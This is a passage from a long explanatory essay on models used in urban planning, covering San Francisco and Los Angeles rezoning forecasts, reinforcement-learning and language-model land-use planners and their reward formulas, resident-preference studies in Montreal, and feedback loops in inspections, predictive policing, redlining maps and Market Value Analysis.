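Models trained on past construction have little data from areas where the rules kept apartments out. In San Francisco, developers built only 10 percent of new housing in the "housing opportunity areas", which cover more than half the city. They built no homes from 2000 to 2024 in the part of the Richmond district that the plan rezones, and only 15 in the Outer Sunset.

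Based on this history, the economist's model gives a parcel in the Richmond about one sixteenth the odds of development of an otherwise similar parcel downtown. Because so few projects were built there, the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about one forty-seventh to one sixth.

By contrast, moving a parcel from single-family zoning to the most flexible apartment zoning multiplies its odds by about 156 in the model. The model learned that number by comparing different places, few of which had been rezoned in this way. Romem warns that zoning in Los Angeles may be looser where demand is strong or neighbors' opposition is weak, so new rules might produce fewer homes than the model predicts.

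The forecast for a house lot in the Richmond multiplies these two uncertain numbers. If the district's penalty comes from slow permits or organized opposition, recent state laws that limit both could make the forecast too low. If it comes from owners who like their houses and don't want to sell, the penalty will probably last. Past records can't show which explanation is right.

The chance of development matters when a city chooses which neighborhoods to rezone. Suppose 1,000 parcels in a poorer district each have a 3 percent chance of development, and 1,000 in a richer district each have a 0.5 percent chance because that district has never allowed apartments. If each parcel could add 20 homes, rezoning the poorer district yields 600 expected homes and rezoning the richer one yields 100. A city that only wanted to maximize expected homes would keep choosing the poorer district. If a city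 instead counts only the homes its zoning allows, it can rezone rich neighborhoods for apartments that nobody builds.

California law partly guards against the first outcome by requiring cities to allow more housing in well-off areas, and San Francisco put most of its new capacity there. That requirement has to come from outside the model. AB 1397 itself directs cities to consider past experience and development trends, which favor places that already have construction.

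### Who might have to move

San Francisco's economist estimated that the rezoning would lead to the loss of 463 to 1,031 existing homes over twenty years, or 5 to 7 for every 100 added. The model doesn't predict how many of the lost homes would be rent-controlled or how many tenants would face eviction. Demolitions of rent-controlled homes have been rare, so there is little data to train on, and the plan changes the incentives that kept them rare. Planners accepted an amendment that bars the demolition of rent-controlled buildings with three or more homes.

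The expected benefits are small for each person but widely spread. The economist predicted that the added supply would lower housing prices by 2.5 to 4.2 percent compared with the old zoning, or $903 to $1,529 a year on an average apartment at today's rents. The report's ratio of $22 of benefit for each dollar of cost includes disruption to businesses but leaves out the losses of evicted tenants. Those losses might not change the overall conclusion, but they would fall on a few households.

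### When the forecasts can be checked

San Francisco's housing element requires more rezoning and fewer constraints on building if the city has issued too few building permits by January 31, 2027. Los Angeles's planning period ends in 2029 and San Francisco's in 2031, while the economist's forecast runs to 2045.

Los Angeles issues 15,000 permits a year, about a quarter of the 57,000 it would need, which is roughly what Romem's model implied. San Francisco's plan is less than a year old, so there is little to learn about it yet from completed buildings.

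A single large project can also exceed a neighborhood forecast without refuting it, because an expected value averages over many parcels where nothing is built and a few where a lot is. In November 2026 planners approved 848 homes on a supermarket site in the Marina, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Marina Safeway Towers Approved by SF Planning* (2026). The economist had expected the rezoned part of that district to produce 126 to 263 homes in twenty years under the old rules. The approval came under a separate state law, and a federal lawsuit over contaminated soil could still overturn it.

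Counting the homes built will show whether the predicted totals were right, but not how many of those homes the plan caused. Since July 2026 another state law, SB 79, has required cities to allow taller buildings near transit or adopt an equivalent plan. San Francisco chose its own plan, which the pro-housing group San Francisco YIMBY calls unlawful in *A Deep Dive into San Francisco's Illegal Efforts to Evade State Law* (2026). Because that law, interest rates and construction costs are all changing at once, researchers would have to compare rezoned parcels with similar ones whose rules stayed the same to isolate the plan's effect.

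## Reinforcement learning for land use: a reward function for a neighborhood

The housing models in San Francisco and Los Angeles predict what owners will build under rules written by people. In *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a program to draw the land-use plan itself. It places schools, clinics, shops, parks and roads in a neighborhood of a few square kilometers, and it learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. This reward is the program's objective written as a formula, so anyone can check what counts as a good neighborhood.

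The researchers tested the program on maps of two Beijing neighborhoods and an invented one, and they do not report that any city adopted or built one of its plans. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team reach milestone in intelligent urban planning* announces a model and a way for planners to work with it, rather than an adopted plan. It is unclear whether any city has built from such a plan since.

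### From a map to a series of choices

The program works on a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each piece of land, stretch of road or plot boundary, and junction is a point, and a link joins two points if the things they represent touch. The same program can therefore handle both regular grids and irregular street layouts.

Before the program starts, people set how much of each land use the plan must contain (one example calls for 60 percent housing, 15 percent parks, four schools and one hospital) and the minimum size of each plot. They also fix the order of placement, with hospitals first, then schools, clinics, recreation, housing, parks, offices and businesses. The program chooses only where each one goes, by picking a link between a vacant piece of land and a junction. Hand-written rules then cut a plot of suitable shape at that spot. Any leftover land becomes open space. In a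 second stage, the program turns some plot boundaries into roads, one at a time.

A plan can take about 100 placements with up to 4,000 possible locations for each, so there are far too many combinations to check one by one. The program learns from complete plans. It gets a reward only after the last placement, so the training has to determine which earlier choices helped. One neural network gives each possible location a probability, and another predicts the final reward from a half-finished plan. When a placement leads to a better result than predicted, the training makes similar placements slightly more likely. Training on more than a million plans took two to three days on one graphics processor. Early plans put facilities of the same type next to each other, and later ones spread them out.

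### The reward formula

For land use, the reward is

reward = α × services + green space,

where α is a weight that people choose. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

The services measure covers education, medical care, work, shopping and entertainment. A block of housing gets a fifth of a point for each type of service within 500 meters, and the program averages the scores over all the blocks. Zheng and colleagues present this as a test of the "15-minute city", where residents can reach daily needs within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle. Most people walk 500 meters in six or seven minutes, so the test is stricter than the 15-minute standard, although it measures straight-line distance and real routes are longer. The green-space measure is the share of housing land within 300 meters of a park or open space.

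Roads have a separate reward that averages three things: the length of road per unit of land, how well the network connects without dead ends, and whether it avoids segments longer than 600 meters or shorter than 100. The formula does not count vehicles or trips.

### How one weight changes the preferred plan

The researchers produced one plan that emphasized services and another that emphasized green space. The first scored 0.71 on services and 0.60 on green space, and the second scored 0.43 on services and 0.89 on green space. The table applies three weights to both plans.

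| Weight on services (α) | Reward for the services plan | Reward for the green plan | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 0.71 + 0.60 = 2.02 | 2 × 0.43 + 0.89 = 1.75 | Services |
| 1 | 0.71 + 0.60 = 1.31 | 0.43 + 0.89 = 1.32 | Green, barely |
| 0.5 | 0.355 + 0.60 = 0.955 | 0.215 + 0.89 = 1.105 | Green |

The preference switches at a weight of about 1.04. The researchers trained the program with a weight of 2 for the first plan and 0.5 for the second. They also changed the required numbers of facilities and parks, so the weight was not the only reason the layouts differed.

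The main plan for Huilongguan, one of the Beijing neighborhoods, seems to have used a weight of 4, because the best reward in the study's supplement, 3.57, equals 4 × 0.71 + 0.73. At that weight, one percentage point of access to services is worth four points of access to green space. This is a judgment about what residents need, but the researchers treat it as a technical setting, and the supplement to *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* reports tests of different weights in the same section as tests of the number of layers in the neural network.

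### Comparison with planners and other algorithms

The Beijing tests covered Huilongguan and Dahongmen, each about 4 square kilometers. The researchers kept the existing roads and housing and treated most of the other land as vacant. Eight professional planners with 3 to 13 years of experience worked from the same map and requirements. The researchers also ran several other algorithms, including a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines its best attempts, and a version of their own program that ignored the links in the graph.

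| Who made the plan | Huilongguan: services | Huilongguan: green space | Dahongmen: services | Dahongmen: green space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Program without graph links | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Average of eight planners | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Best planner on each measure | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Full program | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

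The program beat every planner on both services and green space in Dahongmen. In Huilongguan, one planner tied with it on services, but that planner's plan scored only 0.40 on green space.

The program was trained to raise these same measures and had practiced on them more than a million times. The description of the planners' task mentions the map and the required quantities but not the scoring formulas. The table is good evidence that the program can maximize these two formulas, but much weaker evidence that residents would be better off with its plans.

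The number of facilities also mattered more than their layout. When the researchers required two of each facility in Huilongguan, about 30 percent of housing blocks had a given service nearby, compared with 55 percent when they required four. That gain of 25 points is more than three times the program's lead over the average planner there, but the reward does not include the cost of the extra facilities.

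A second comparison used designers' votes, a measure the program had not trained on. Five planners and the program each designed both neighborhoods around the same broad concepts, such as a recreation center or a business corridor. A hundred designers with postgraduate-level training then chose between pairs of plans without knowing who or what had made them. The program won 68 percent of the votes in Huilongguan, including 85 of 100 in one pair, but only half in Dahongmen. Yet its plan scored higher on both services and green space in four of the five Dahongmen pairs, so the designers evidently considered other qualities too.

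This test had limits. The program's entries came from its five best saved versions, while each planner made one plan per site. The voters were designers, not residents. Zheng and colleagues also report that the program was over 3,000 times faster, taking less than a second where a person took 50 to 100 minutes. This comparison excludes about two days of training.

### What the reward leaves out

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real planning must account for land ownership, public rights of way, segregation and gentrification, and that most of their experiments leave out hundreds of practical rules. In one plan, the program put schools next to hospitals or clinics, which planners avoid to protect students' health. The researchers then blocked such placements and continued training. The new plan followed the rule, the services score stayed at 0.64, and the green space score rose from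 0.71 to 0.75. The same fix can work for other rules, but only if someone specifies them.

The measures are also crude. In the services measure, a block with 200 residents counts as much as one with 2,000. A school within 500 meters counts in full even if it has no places left, while a school any farther away doesn't count at all. In the green space measure, a leftover patch of land can count as much as a park. When the researchers put less weight on services, the program learned to leave land vacant in different parts of the neighborhood, because the vacant land would become open space and raise the reward.

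The calculation barely accounts for existing shops, workplaces and their owners. The program starts from a map on which most land without housing is already empty, so clearing that land does not lower the reward. The reward would also stay the same if better services pushed up rents and forced current tenants to leave.

The reward formula also leaves out time. The program places hospitals first because they depend most on existing roads, but this order is not a construction schedule. The formula rates only the finished neighborhood, so two versions of a plan would earn the same reward if one opened its school in year 2 and the other in year 12. It doesn't count children who grow up before the school opens, or a shop that closes because too few customers have moved in. The researchers suggest connecting the program to a simulation of how a city develops, but did not do so in this study.

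### Language models as planners and stand-in residents

Researchers have since begun using language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025), a survey of this work, distinguishes between tools that help governments make decisions and tools meant to involve residents and other interested groups. *UrbanPlanBench* (2025) tested language models on planning principles, professional knowledge and regulations. The models did much better than guessing but had a limited grasp of the subject. That result dates from April 2025 and is weak evidence about current models. The benchmark also didn't test whether a model can lay out a neighborhood.

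*Intelli-Planner* (Yong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with reinforcement learning. The language model uses a goal written in ordinary language and data on local residents to set targets for each land use. It also suggests uses for each plot, which the learning program becomes more likely to try. The reward adds up scores for services, green space, economy, equity and satisfaction, all weighted equally.

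The equity score depends on the gap between the housing closest to a school or hospital and the housing farthest from one. A neighborhood where everyone lived equally far from these facilities would get full marks for equity even if the trips were long, but long trips would lower its services score. For satisfaction, the language model rated each plan from "poor" to "excellent" in the roles of residents, developers and government, without any actual residents taking part.

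The researchers tested the system on 34 plots in Beijing, 52 in the Chicago area and 57 in Madrid. Its plans scored 3.63, 4.21 and 4.08 out of 5, compared with 2.51, 3.20 and 3.21 for the existing neighborhoods. But plans that assigned uses to the plots at random also scored higher than the existing neighborhoods in all three places. Yong and colleagues suggest that plans made decades ago may not fit current goals. It seems at least as likely that the five measures leave out much of what makes a neighborhood work.

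Weighting the measures equally is also a choice, and it can determine which plan scores highest. In Madrid, a rival method that relied entirely on a language model scored 0.81 on equity, compared with 0.59 for Intelli-Planner, but its total was 0.09 lower. The rival would have had the higher total if equity had counted one and a half times as much as each other measure, although Intelli-Planner might have found a better plan if the researchers had retrained it with that weight. In Chicago, a version of Intelli-Planner without the language model did slightly better on the four calculated measures combined. The full system had a higher total only because the simulated residents, developers and officials preferred its plan, and their ratings were part of the reward it had trained on.

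### Learning from residents in Montreal

In *Street review*, Mushkani and Koseki (2025) interviewed 28 Montreal residents, many from groups that planners often overlook. Twelve of them then rated photographs of 60 spots on 20 streets, using a scale of 1 to 4 for accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. The researchers trained a model to predict these ratings separately for six groups, such as elderly women and people with mobility impairments, and used it to score about 45,000 street photographs across the city.

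In a test on held-out photographs, the model explained 89 percent of the variation in ratings. As the study describes it, the test covered only about nine of the 60 spots, and other spots on the same streets may have been in the training data. The groups were also tiny. Only two participants had mobility impairments, so the citywide map for that group extrapolates from their opinions.

The correlations between criteria also differed between the model's predictions and the residents' ratings. In the residents' ratings, inclusivity was about equally correlated with accessibility (0.55) and aesthetics (0.54). In the model's predictions, it was more strongly correlated with aesthetics (0.64) than with accessibility (0.51). None of these studies used residents' ratings as the reward for a program that designs neighborhoods. If someone used this model's predictions as the reward, the program might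 raise predicted inclusivity by making streets prettier without making them more accessible.

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports that residents also disagreed with each other, more about inclusivity than about aesthetics. Talking in small groups brought their ratings closer on all four criteria, but some differences remained. They disagreed about inclusivity even when the photographs were clear, so poor images were not the only cause. *Negotiative Alignment* (2025), which draws on similar interviews and focus groups, argues for keeping such disagreements visible instead of averaging them away.

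In a larger project, *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) collected preferences about imaginary places. They worked with 30 community organizations for two years and reduced 634 ideas about inclusive public space to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Eighteen people then compared pairs of AI-generated images of streets, parks and squares, which produced 37,710 usable comparisons. For each pair, they saw three of the criteria and could prefer either image or neither.

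The researchers used these preferences to adjust an image generator, but their training method needed a single winner for each pair, so they combined each person's separate preferences by majority vote. If someone preferred the left image for safety and comfort and the right one for inclusivity, the left image won, and the training data omitted the preference on inclusivity. The method also did not use neutral answers.

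In a later workshop, residents compared images from the adjusted generator and the original. They preferred the adjusted one 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. (The first paper gives the total as 2,200, but these counts add up to 2,100.) When residents had a preference, they chose the adjusted generator 70 percent of the time. Its images had clearer walkways and more seating, but did not reliably include ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages. Some prompts about safety produced images with police or security guards, which can make a place feel less safe to people who expect to be stopped.

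So far there are only proposals for how cities should use such tools. In *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, Mushkani (2026) suggests that a city keep a record of which criteria have agreed benchmarks and which remain contested. Standing panels of residents would update the record and could recommend pausing a system. The city could not use street scores for enforcement or decisions about individuals, or present generated images as evidence of public support. Mushkani works through a street redesign as an example but does not report a trial, and acknowledges that the scheme depends on cities funding residents' participation and giving it real authority.

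## When a city's decisions shape its own data

The land-use programs score a neighborhood once, when the plan is finished. Most models that cities actually use run again every season or year, on data that earlier decisions helped produce.

The resulting feedback loop can distort the city's records or change the neighborhoods themselves. The records fill up with problems from the places the city already checks, which better data can correct. But if a city withholds money from an area because it expects decline, the lack of money can help cause the decline. Better data do much less to fix this second loop, because the existing data may already describe the declining area quite accurately.

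### Sixty records against forty

Suppose a city has two districts, north and south, and 10 percent of the buildings in each have a violation. The city has recorded 60 past violations in the north and 40 in the south, because its inspectors used to work mostly in the north. It can make 100 inspections a year.

If the city sends every inspector to the district with more records, they find 10 violations in the north, and the counts become 70 in the north and 40 in the south. A year later they are 80 and 40. Conditions in the south are just as bad, but the city won't find out as long as it sends every inspector north.

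Splitting the inspections in proportion to the records doesn't correct the error, though it looks fairer. Inspectors find 6 violations in 60 visits to the north and 4 in 40 visits to the south, so the counts rise to 66 and 44. The north still has 60 percent of the records and will get 60 percent of next year's visits. On average, this split continues indefinitely.

As in the earlier example of a city divided by a river, dividing violations by visits would show that the two districts are alike.

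### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this kind of loop mathematically. Its model is an urn with, say, 60 red balls for the northern district and 40 black balls for the southern one. Each day the police department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same color.

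The assumptions favor the department. The officer discovers crime at each district's true rate, which never changes. The department keeps only a count of crimes, and at first all of its records come from the officer's visits. It aims to give each district a share of police equal to its share of crime.

When the true rates are equal, the long-run split of visits depends partly on luck. With 60 and 40 balls at the start, the north's share will probably settle between 50 and 70 percent. With one ball of each color at the start, every split is equally likely, so the events of the first few days could leave two identical districts with very different amounts of policing.

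In the urn model, the district with the higher true crime rate eventually gets nearly all the visits, however small the difference. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, the second district's share approaches 100 percent, whereas an allocation in proportion to crime would give it 52 percent.

This result is alarming, but it can take a very long time to appear. In the basic urn, if the 11 percent district starts with the 40 records and the other with the 60, the two counts would typically take about 65,000 visits to become equal, or 650 years at 100 visits a year. The loop runs much faster if the rates are far apart, if the department discards old records so that each new one counts for more, or if it sends everyone to the top-ranked district. For a city that has similar districts and keeps its old records, the more realistic worry is that the starting imbalance never goes away.

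Ensign and colleagues also used drug-crime data from Oakland, California, in simulations that involved no police department. The area with the most police records had 609 incidents, and another area, chosen at random, had 7. Estimates based on public health surveys were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 drug-use incidents per day. The first area thus had 87 times as many recorded incidents but only 1.6 times the estimated drug use. Allocating police in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 61 percent of them to the first area, but the simulated department ended up sending all of them there. PredPol, a commercial program for predicting crime, also failed to settle on the right split in simulations with the same data.

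Reports from residents weaken the loop, because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. Suppose the true crime rates in two districts are 10 and 20 percent, and the department gives equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries. Under the paper's formula, the district with more crime then gets about 73 percent of the visits. That is much closer to its 67 percent share of crime than the 100 percent it would get without residents' reports. But this result assumes that residents everywhere report at the true rate, and New York's 311 data show large differences in how readily people report.

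### Counting each finding by the chance of looking

The proposed correction gives a finding less weight if the city was already likely to look in that location. Survey statisticians do the same when some people are more likely than others to be sampled, dividing each response by the person's chance of selection.

In the two-district example, the north gets 60 percent of the visits and yields 6 violations, while the south gets 40 percent and yields 4. Dividing each district's violations by its share of visits gives 10 for both (6 ÷ 0.6 and 4 ÷ 0.4). The city adds 10 to both counts, so the imbalance in the old records gradually matters less. The table shows the expected counts under each rule.

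| Rule for the 100 yearly inspections | After 1 year (north, south) | After 2 years | After 10 years | North's share after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the district with more records | 70, 40 | 80, 40 | 160, 40 | 80% |
| In proportion to records | 66, 44 | 72, 48 | 120, 80 | 60% |
| In proportion to weighted records | 70, 50 | 80, 60 | 160, 140 | 53% |

Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding findings at random. If a district receives 90 percent of the visits, the department throws away 90 percent of what officers find there, and only 10 percent of what they find in the other district. The filtering happens before the data reach the prediction program, so a city could use it with software whose inner workings it can't see. With this filter, PredPol's predictions in the Oakland simulations still fluctuated, but around the right split.

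Weighting cannot help a district that the city never visits, since there are no findings to weight. It also works poorly when visits are rare. If the south got only one of the 100 inspections a year, inspectors would find nothing there in nine years out of ten and, in the tenth, a single violation that counted as 100.

### From patrols to building inspections

The urn model partly fits building inspections because inspectors, like patrol officers, mostly record violations where their managers send them. But inspection departments usually log visits that find no violations, so they can calculate a violation rate, and many must eventually visit every restaurant or apartment building. A model trained on the age and ownership of buildings can also use what inspectors find in the north of a city to score similar buildings in the south, which an urn with two colors of ball cannot represent.

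Inspection data has an added problem because inspectors vary in strictness. The urn model assumes that officers discover problems at the true rate, but Chicago's health inspectors cited critical violations at very different rates even in the same restaurants. If strict inspectors cover the north, dividing violations by the number of visits does not remove the effect of their strictness. Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction might not work when recorded rates no longer track true rates.

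Researchers have measured parts of this loop in real cities: Chicago's uneven citations, New York's uneven reporting, and early excavation data from Flint that came mostly from homes where staff expected lead. The evidence for the full loop, in which a skewed list produces skewed records and then a more skewed list, comes from theory and simulation.

### Five points where a decision can feed back

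A ranked list can affect more than the next year's labels. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and sorts feedback loops by what the decision changes. Most of its examples concern loans, college admissions and online recommendations. The table applies its categories to city services.

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | How it could happen in a city |
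|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Which cases come up for a decision | Residents whose requests go unanswered stop calling 311 |
| Individual | The real condition of a person or place | Landlords stop replacing alarms where inspectors never come |
| Feature | The facts that analysts feed into the model | A visit resets "time since last inspection" |
| Model | Which labels enter the training data | Only inspected buildings get a label |
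| Outcome | The result itself, before anyone records it | An inspector who knows a building ranks high searches harder and cites more |

Several of these feedback loops can operate at once, and they call for different remedies. The urn is an example of a model loop, which leaves some places under-represented in the data. An individual loop produces what Pagan and colleagues call historical bias, in which the data accurately measure differences that past decisions helped create.

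Feedback can also reduce errors. In one of the paper's simulations, a website underestimated one group's interest in an item, then corrected its estimate as it recorded people's clicks. And inspections may deter violations. Pagan and colleagues describe a model in which incidents become more common where inspectors never go and less common where they go often. A city that followed this model would have good reason to keep moving its inspectors around, but its records would not show problems growing in the places they had left.

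### Lending maps and neighborhood decline

The best long-run evidence on whether a neighborhood's grade can change its future comes from maps that people drew by hand. Between 1935 and 1940, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency that refinanced mortgages during the Depression, mapped 239 American cities. With advice from local brokers and appraisers, it graded neighborhoods from A, the safest for lenders, to D, the riskiest, which it colored red. Race often determined the grade. The maps are a common explanation for the word "redlining", which means denying people credit because of who lives in their neighborhood.

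The red areas were already poorer than others, so simply comparing the two would prove little. *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) compared homes within a quarter mile of the borders between grades, using data from 149 cities. Even there, the gap between the two sides had been widening before the maps existed. The researchers therefore drew artificial borders on a grid and gave the most weight to those where the gap had widened in the same way up to 1930. They used these borders to estimate what would have happened without a difference in grade.

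Between 1930 and 1970, the gap in the Black share of the population between the D and C sides grew about 11 percentage points more at the real borders than at the artificial ones. The gap in house values widened at the real borders from about 16 percent in 1930 to 27 percent in 1980, while at the artificial ones it had disappeared by 1950. Home ownership was also lower on the D side. A second test used only borders that were unlikely places for a line according to the statistical model, where the two sides had been nearly identical before the maps. It gave a similar result for the Black share, 9 percentage points by 1970.

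The borders between B and C areas are especially informative because almost no Black residents lived on either side before the maps. Gaps opened there too, and the housing gaps were somewhat larger and lasted longer than those at the borders between C and D areas. Across whole neighborhoods, Aaronson and colleagues estimate that the maps could explain only 15 to 30 percent of the gaps between C and D areas in home ownership and Black population share from 1950 to 1980, and only 40 percent of the gap in house values.

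### Who used the maps

The maps could do this damage only if lenders or federal officials acted on them, and historians disagree about whether they did. In *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (2021), Fishback, Rose and colleagues traced more than 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro through county land records. The HOLC had made 90 percent of its loans before it began drawing maps, and it lent widely in areas it later colored red. Black residents made up 4 percent of homeowners in Baltimore and about 10 percent of the agency's borrowers there.

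By contrast, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages issued by private lenders, insured few loans to Black borrowers. In the 1930s loan records, Fishback and colleagues found 25 such loans in Baltimore, one in Greensboro and none in Peoria. The FHA was already avoiding poor central neighborhoods in 1935 and 1936, before the maps of these cities existed, and its pattern barely changed afterwards. The HOLC also tried to keep its maps inside the government. Fishback and colleagues conclude that scholars should attribute the legacy of redlining mainly to the FHA and should reconsider why the patterns on the HOLC maps lasted so long. Other research by Fishback and a different team found that the maps reflected existing segregation and did not create it, according to NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021).

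This is a serious challenge to the border study. If the mapmakers were good at predicting which streets would decline, a border could predict later gaps without causing them. One test by Aaronson and colleagues largely avoids this problem. The HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, so the test compares 27 mapped cities just above that size with 26 unmapped ones just below it. From 1930 to 1980, home ownership rose from 48 to 55 percent in the mapped cities and from 46 to 58 percent in the unmapped ones. The mapmakers' skill can't explain that difference, and neither can the FHA's general policy, unless it also changed at 40,000 people. But 53 small cities provide only weak evidence about large ones such as Chicago or Baltimore.

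The dispute is mostly about which agency's ratings did the harm. The FHA's methods look more like a modern scoring system than the HOLC's do. In January 1935 the FHA published a study of Peoria that tabulated housing data for all 1,167 city blocks, to test whether such data could be used to rate neighborhood risk. Its officials believed that house prices fell when a neighborhood's racial makeup changed, so they refused to insure mortgages where they expected such a change, which cut buyers there off from cheap, long-term credit. Fishback and colleagues think the FHA's belief about prices was correct at the time and that its refusals probably made the declines worse.

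They did not estimate how much worse, because their loan records show where credit went but not what later happened to the neighborhoods. The argument over whether closing fire companies helped destroy parts of the Bronx has a similar gap.

### Sorting neighborhoods by market strength

Dozens of American governments now commission maps that sort neighborhoods by the strength of their housing markets. The best-known method is Market Value Analysis, or MVA. The Reinvestment Fund, a lender and policy research organization, developed it in 2001 for the mayor of Philadelphia, which then had about 30,000 vacant lots and 25,000 vacant homes. The organization has since completed more than 40 MVAs for city, county and state governments, according to the Reinvestment Fund's *Market Value Analysis*.

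Ira Goldstein, who directed the organization's policy work, explains the method in the Federal Reserve's *Market Value Analysis* (2012). Analysts collect figures such as sale prices, vacancies, foreclosures and owner occupancy for each census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. They put the figures on a common scale and run a cluster analysis, which groups similar places without predicting an outcome or using a label. Staff then drive around the city for several days to check the map against what they see, and revise it if it doesn't match.

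Baltimore's 2008 analysis had nine categories. In category A, the median home sold for $615,915 and hardly any homes had a vacancy notice. In category I, the median price was $36,119, and the number of vacancy notices equaled 27 percent of all homes. The indicators do not include race.

Goldstein argues for using such a map because a city with thousands of empty houses can't rebuild them all and has to choose where to spend. A few scattered renovations in a badly damaged area are unlikely to attract buyers, but if the city spends next to a healthy area, private owners and lenders may add their own money. Different places also need different treatment, such as demolishing whole blocks in one and saving a single empty house in another. Before it had the MVA, Baltimore directed development money by level of need. Afterwards, according to Goldstein, it looked for market strength to build on.

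Goldstein cites Richmond, Virginia, where reviewers found that concentrating federal grants in a few neighborhoods produced much better results than spreading them evenly. This is good evidence for concentrating grants, but weaker evidence that a city should favor the stronger markets, because Richmond chose its neighborhoods by both housing and social criteria.

Safransky (2020), in *Geographies of Algorithmic Violence*, argues that a Market Value Analysis (MVA) makes a political choice look like a technical one. The analysis helps officials decide which neighborhoods to target for investment or disinvestment, and where to upgrade or disconnect services. Safransky warns that it can "potentially lead to a new kind of municipal redlining." A critical article in *Governing* says Detroit officials used an MVA to justify cutting off water and sewer services.

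In July 2011, Detroit announced that it would sort its neighborhoods into steady, transitional and distressed. The more viable areas would get code enforcement and better infrastructure, and the more blighted ones demolition, according to Michigan Public's *Bing* (2011). Arab News' *Detroit to set services by neighborhood condition* describes a less simple division, in which distressed areas would also get better recreation services and transitional ones would get a high concentration of most services. *Varying Levels of Distress and Service in Detroit* (Berg, 2011) quotes the mayor's promise that police, fire, emergency services and trash collection would continue everywhere, while some other services, such as tree trimming, would not. The city had dropped an earlier idea, to pay residents to move to more stable neighborhoods, after fierce opposition, according to the Chicago Fed.

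### How a market map could prove itself right

Suppose homes in two neighborhoods are worth about $100,000. A few lucky sales put one neighborhood at $102,000, and the city invests there. If prices then rise 2 percent a year in that neighborhood and fall 1 percent a year in the other, they will be about $124,000 and $90,000 after ten years. An updated map would correctly show one strong market and one weak one, though the two differed only by luck at the start.

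*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, suggests when such a gap lasts. It models two identical groups competing over generations for scarce places in a program like college. Chance repeatedly opens gaps between the groups, but these fade as long as the program benefits both groups equally. If members of the leading group get even a slight extra boost, the gap becomes permanent. A rule of spending where the market is already stronger resembles that extra boost, although the model is about people rather than neighborhoods.

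The effect depends on the allocation rule, not the map. A city could use the same nine categories but spend the most in category I. Under California's index of disadvantaged communities, an area similarly loses priority as it improves, which tends to close gaps. But money may then go to places where it achieves little, which is Goldstein's objection to targeting by need alone.

Decisions guided by the MVA might also affect the data used to update it. The Reinvestment Fund's 2023 slides for the *Jacksonville Market Value Analysis* list Baltimore among the cities that use the tool to focus code enforcement. Baltimore's map relied partly on vacancy notices. If inspectors use the map to choose where to work and issue more notices there, those areas could look worse in the next update even if the number of empty houses stayed the same. Field checks would catch some of these distortions, because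 staff can see boarded windows from a car.

So far these are reasons to expect harm rather than measurements of it. Researchers could test for it by borrowing the border method. They would find neighboring block groups with almost the same figures but different categories, then compare their public spending, vacancies and prices over the following years. Baltimore would be a good place to start because its map guides the city's capital budget and the Reinvestment Fund has updated it repeatedly, most recently in 2023.

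### What weakens a loop

A city can weaken a feedback loop in its records by choosing some inspections at random. In the invented city with 1,000 apartment buildings, 45 percent of inspections from the ranked list found violations, compared with 15 percent of random inspections. Replacing 10 of the 100 ranked visits with random ones would therefore find at most about three fewer violations a year. But such a small sample can reveal only large errors. After 50 random visits to a district where the true rate is 10 percent, the observed rate could easily be anywhere from 2 to 18 percent. A sample of that size can show that one district is not four times as dangerous as another, but it is far too small to distinguish a rate of 10 percent from 11 percent.

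Surveys that cover every place, such as Kansas City's pavement ratings, provide better training data. Pagan and colleagues note that there is no model loop when new labels arrive regardless of the decision, so a repair model trained on those ratings would not depend on where the city had sent its crews. The ratings could still be wrong if some raters were stricter than others.

Labels that don't depend on the inspector's judgment, such as whether a pipe in Flint is made of lead, also help. They solve only part of the problem, because even objective labels exist only for places that someone inspected.

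Repairs can stop the cycle, provided the model accounts for them. Suppose each of the two districts has 1,000 buildings, 100 of them with violations. The city makes 100 random visits a year in the north and none in the south, and owners permanently repair everything the inspectors find. After five years, about 59 violations remain in the north and 100 in the south, but the file now holds 101 past violations for the north and 40 for the south. If the city used a model based on total counts, it would keep sending inspectors to the safer district. A model based on recent hit rates would at least show that the north was improving.

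None of these measures would undo a loop in the neighborhood itself. A perfect survey of a street that lost its access to credit would only show that its houses were worth less. Undoing the loop requires changing what the city or the lender does, such as by guaranteeing basic services everywhere, as Detroit promised, or by outlawing redlining. Many of the gaps across the borders on the HOLC maps began to shrink after 1970. Aaronson and colleagues suggest that federal laws on fair housing and lending, passed between 1968 and 1977, may have helped, though they did not test this. By 2010, more than seventy years after the agency drew the borders, the gap in house values between C and D areas had fallen to about 3 percent.

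## Choosing an objective for decisions that last decades

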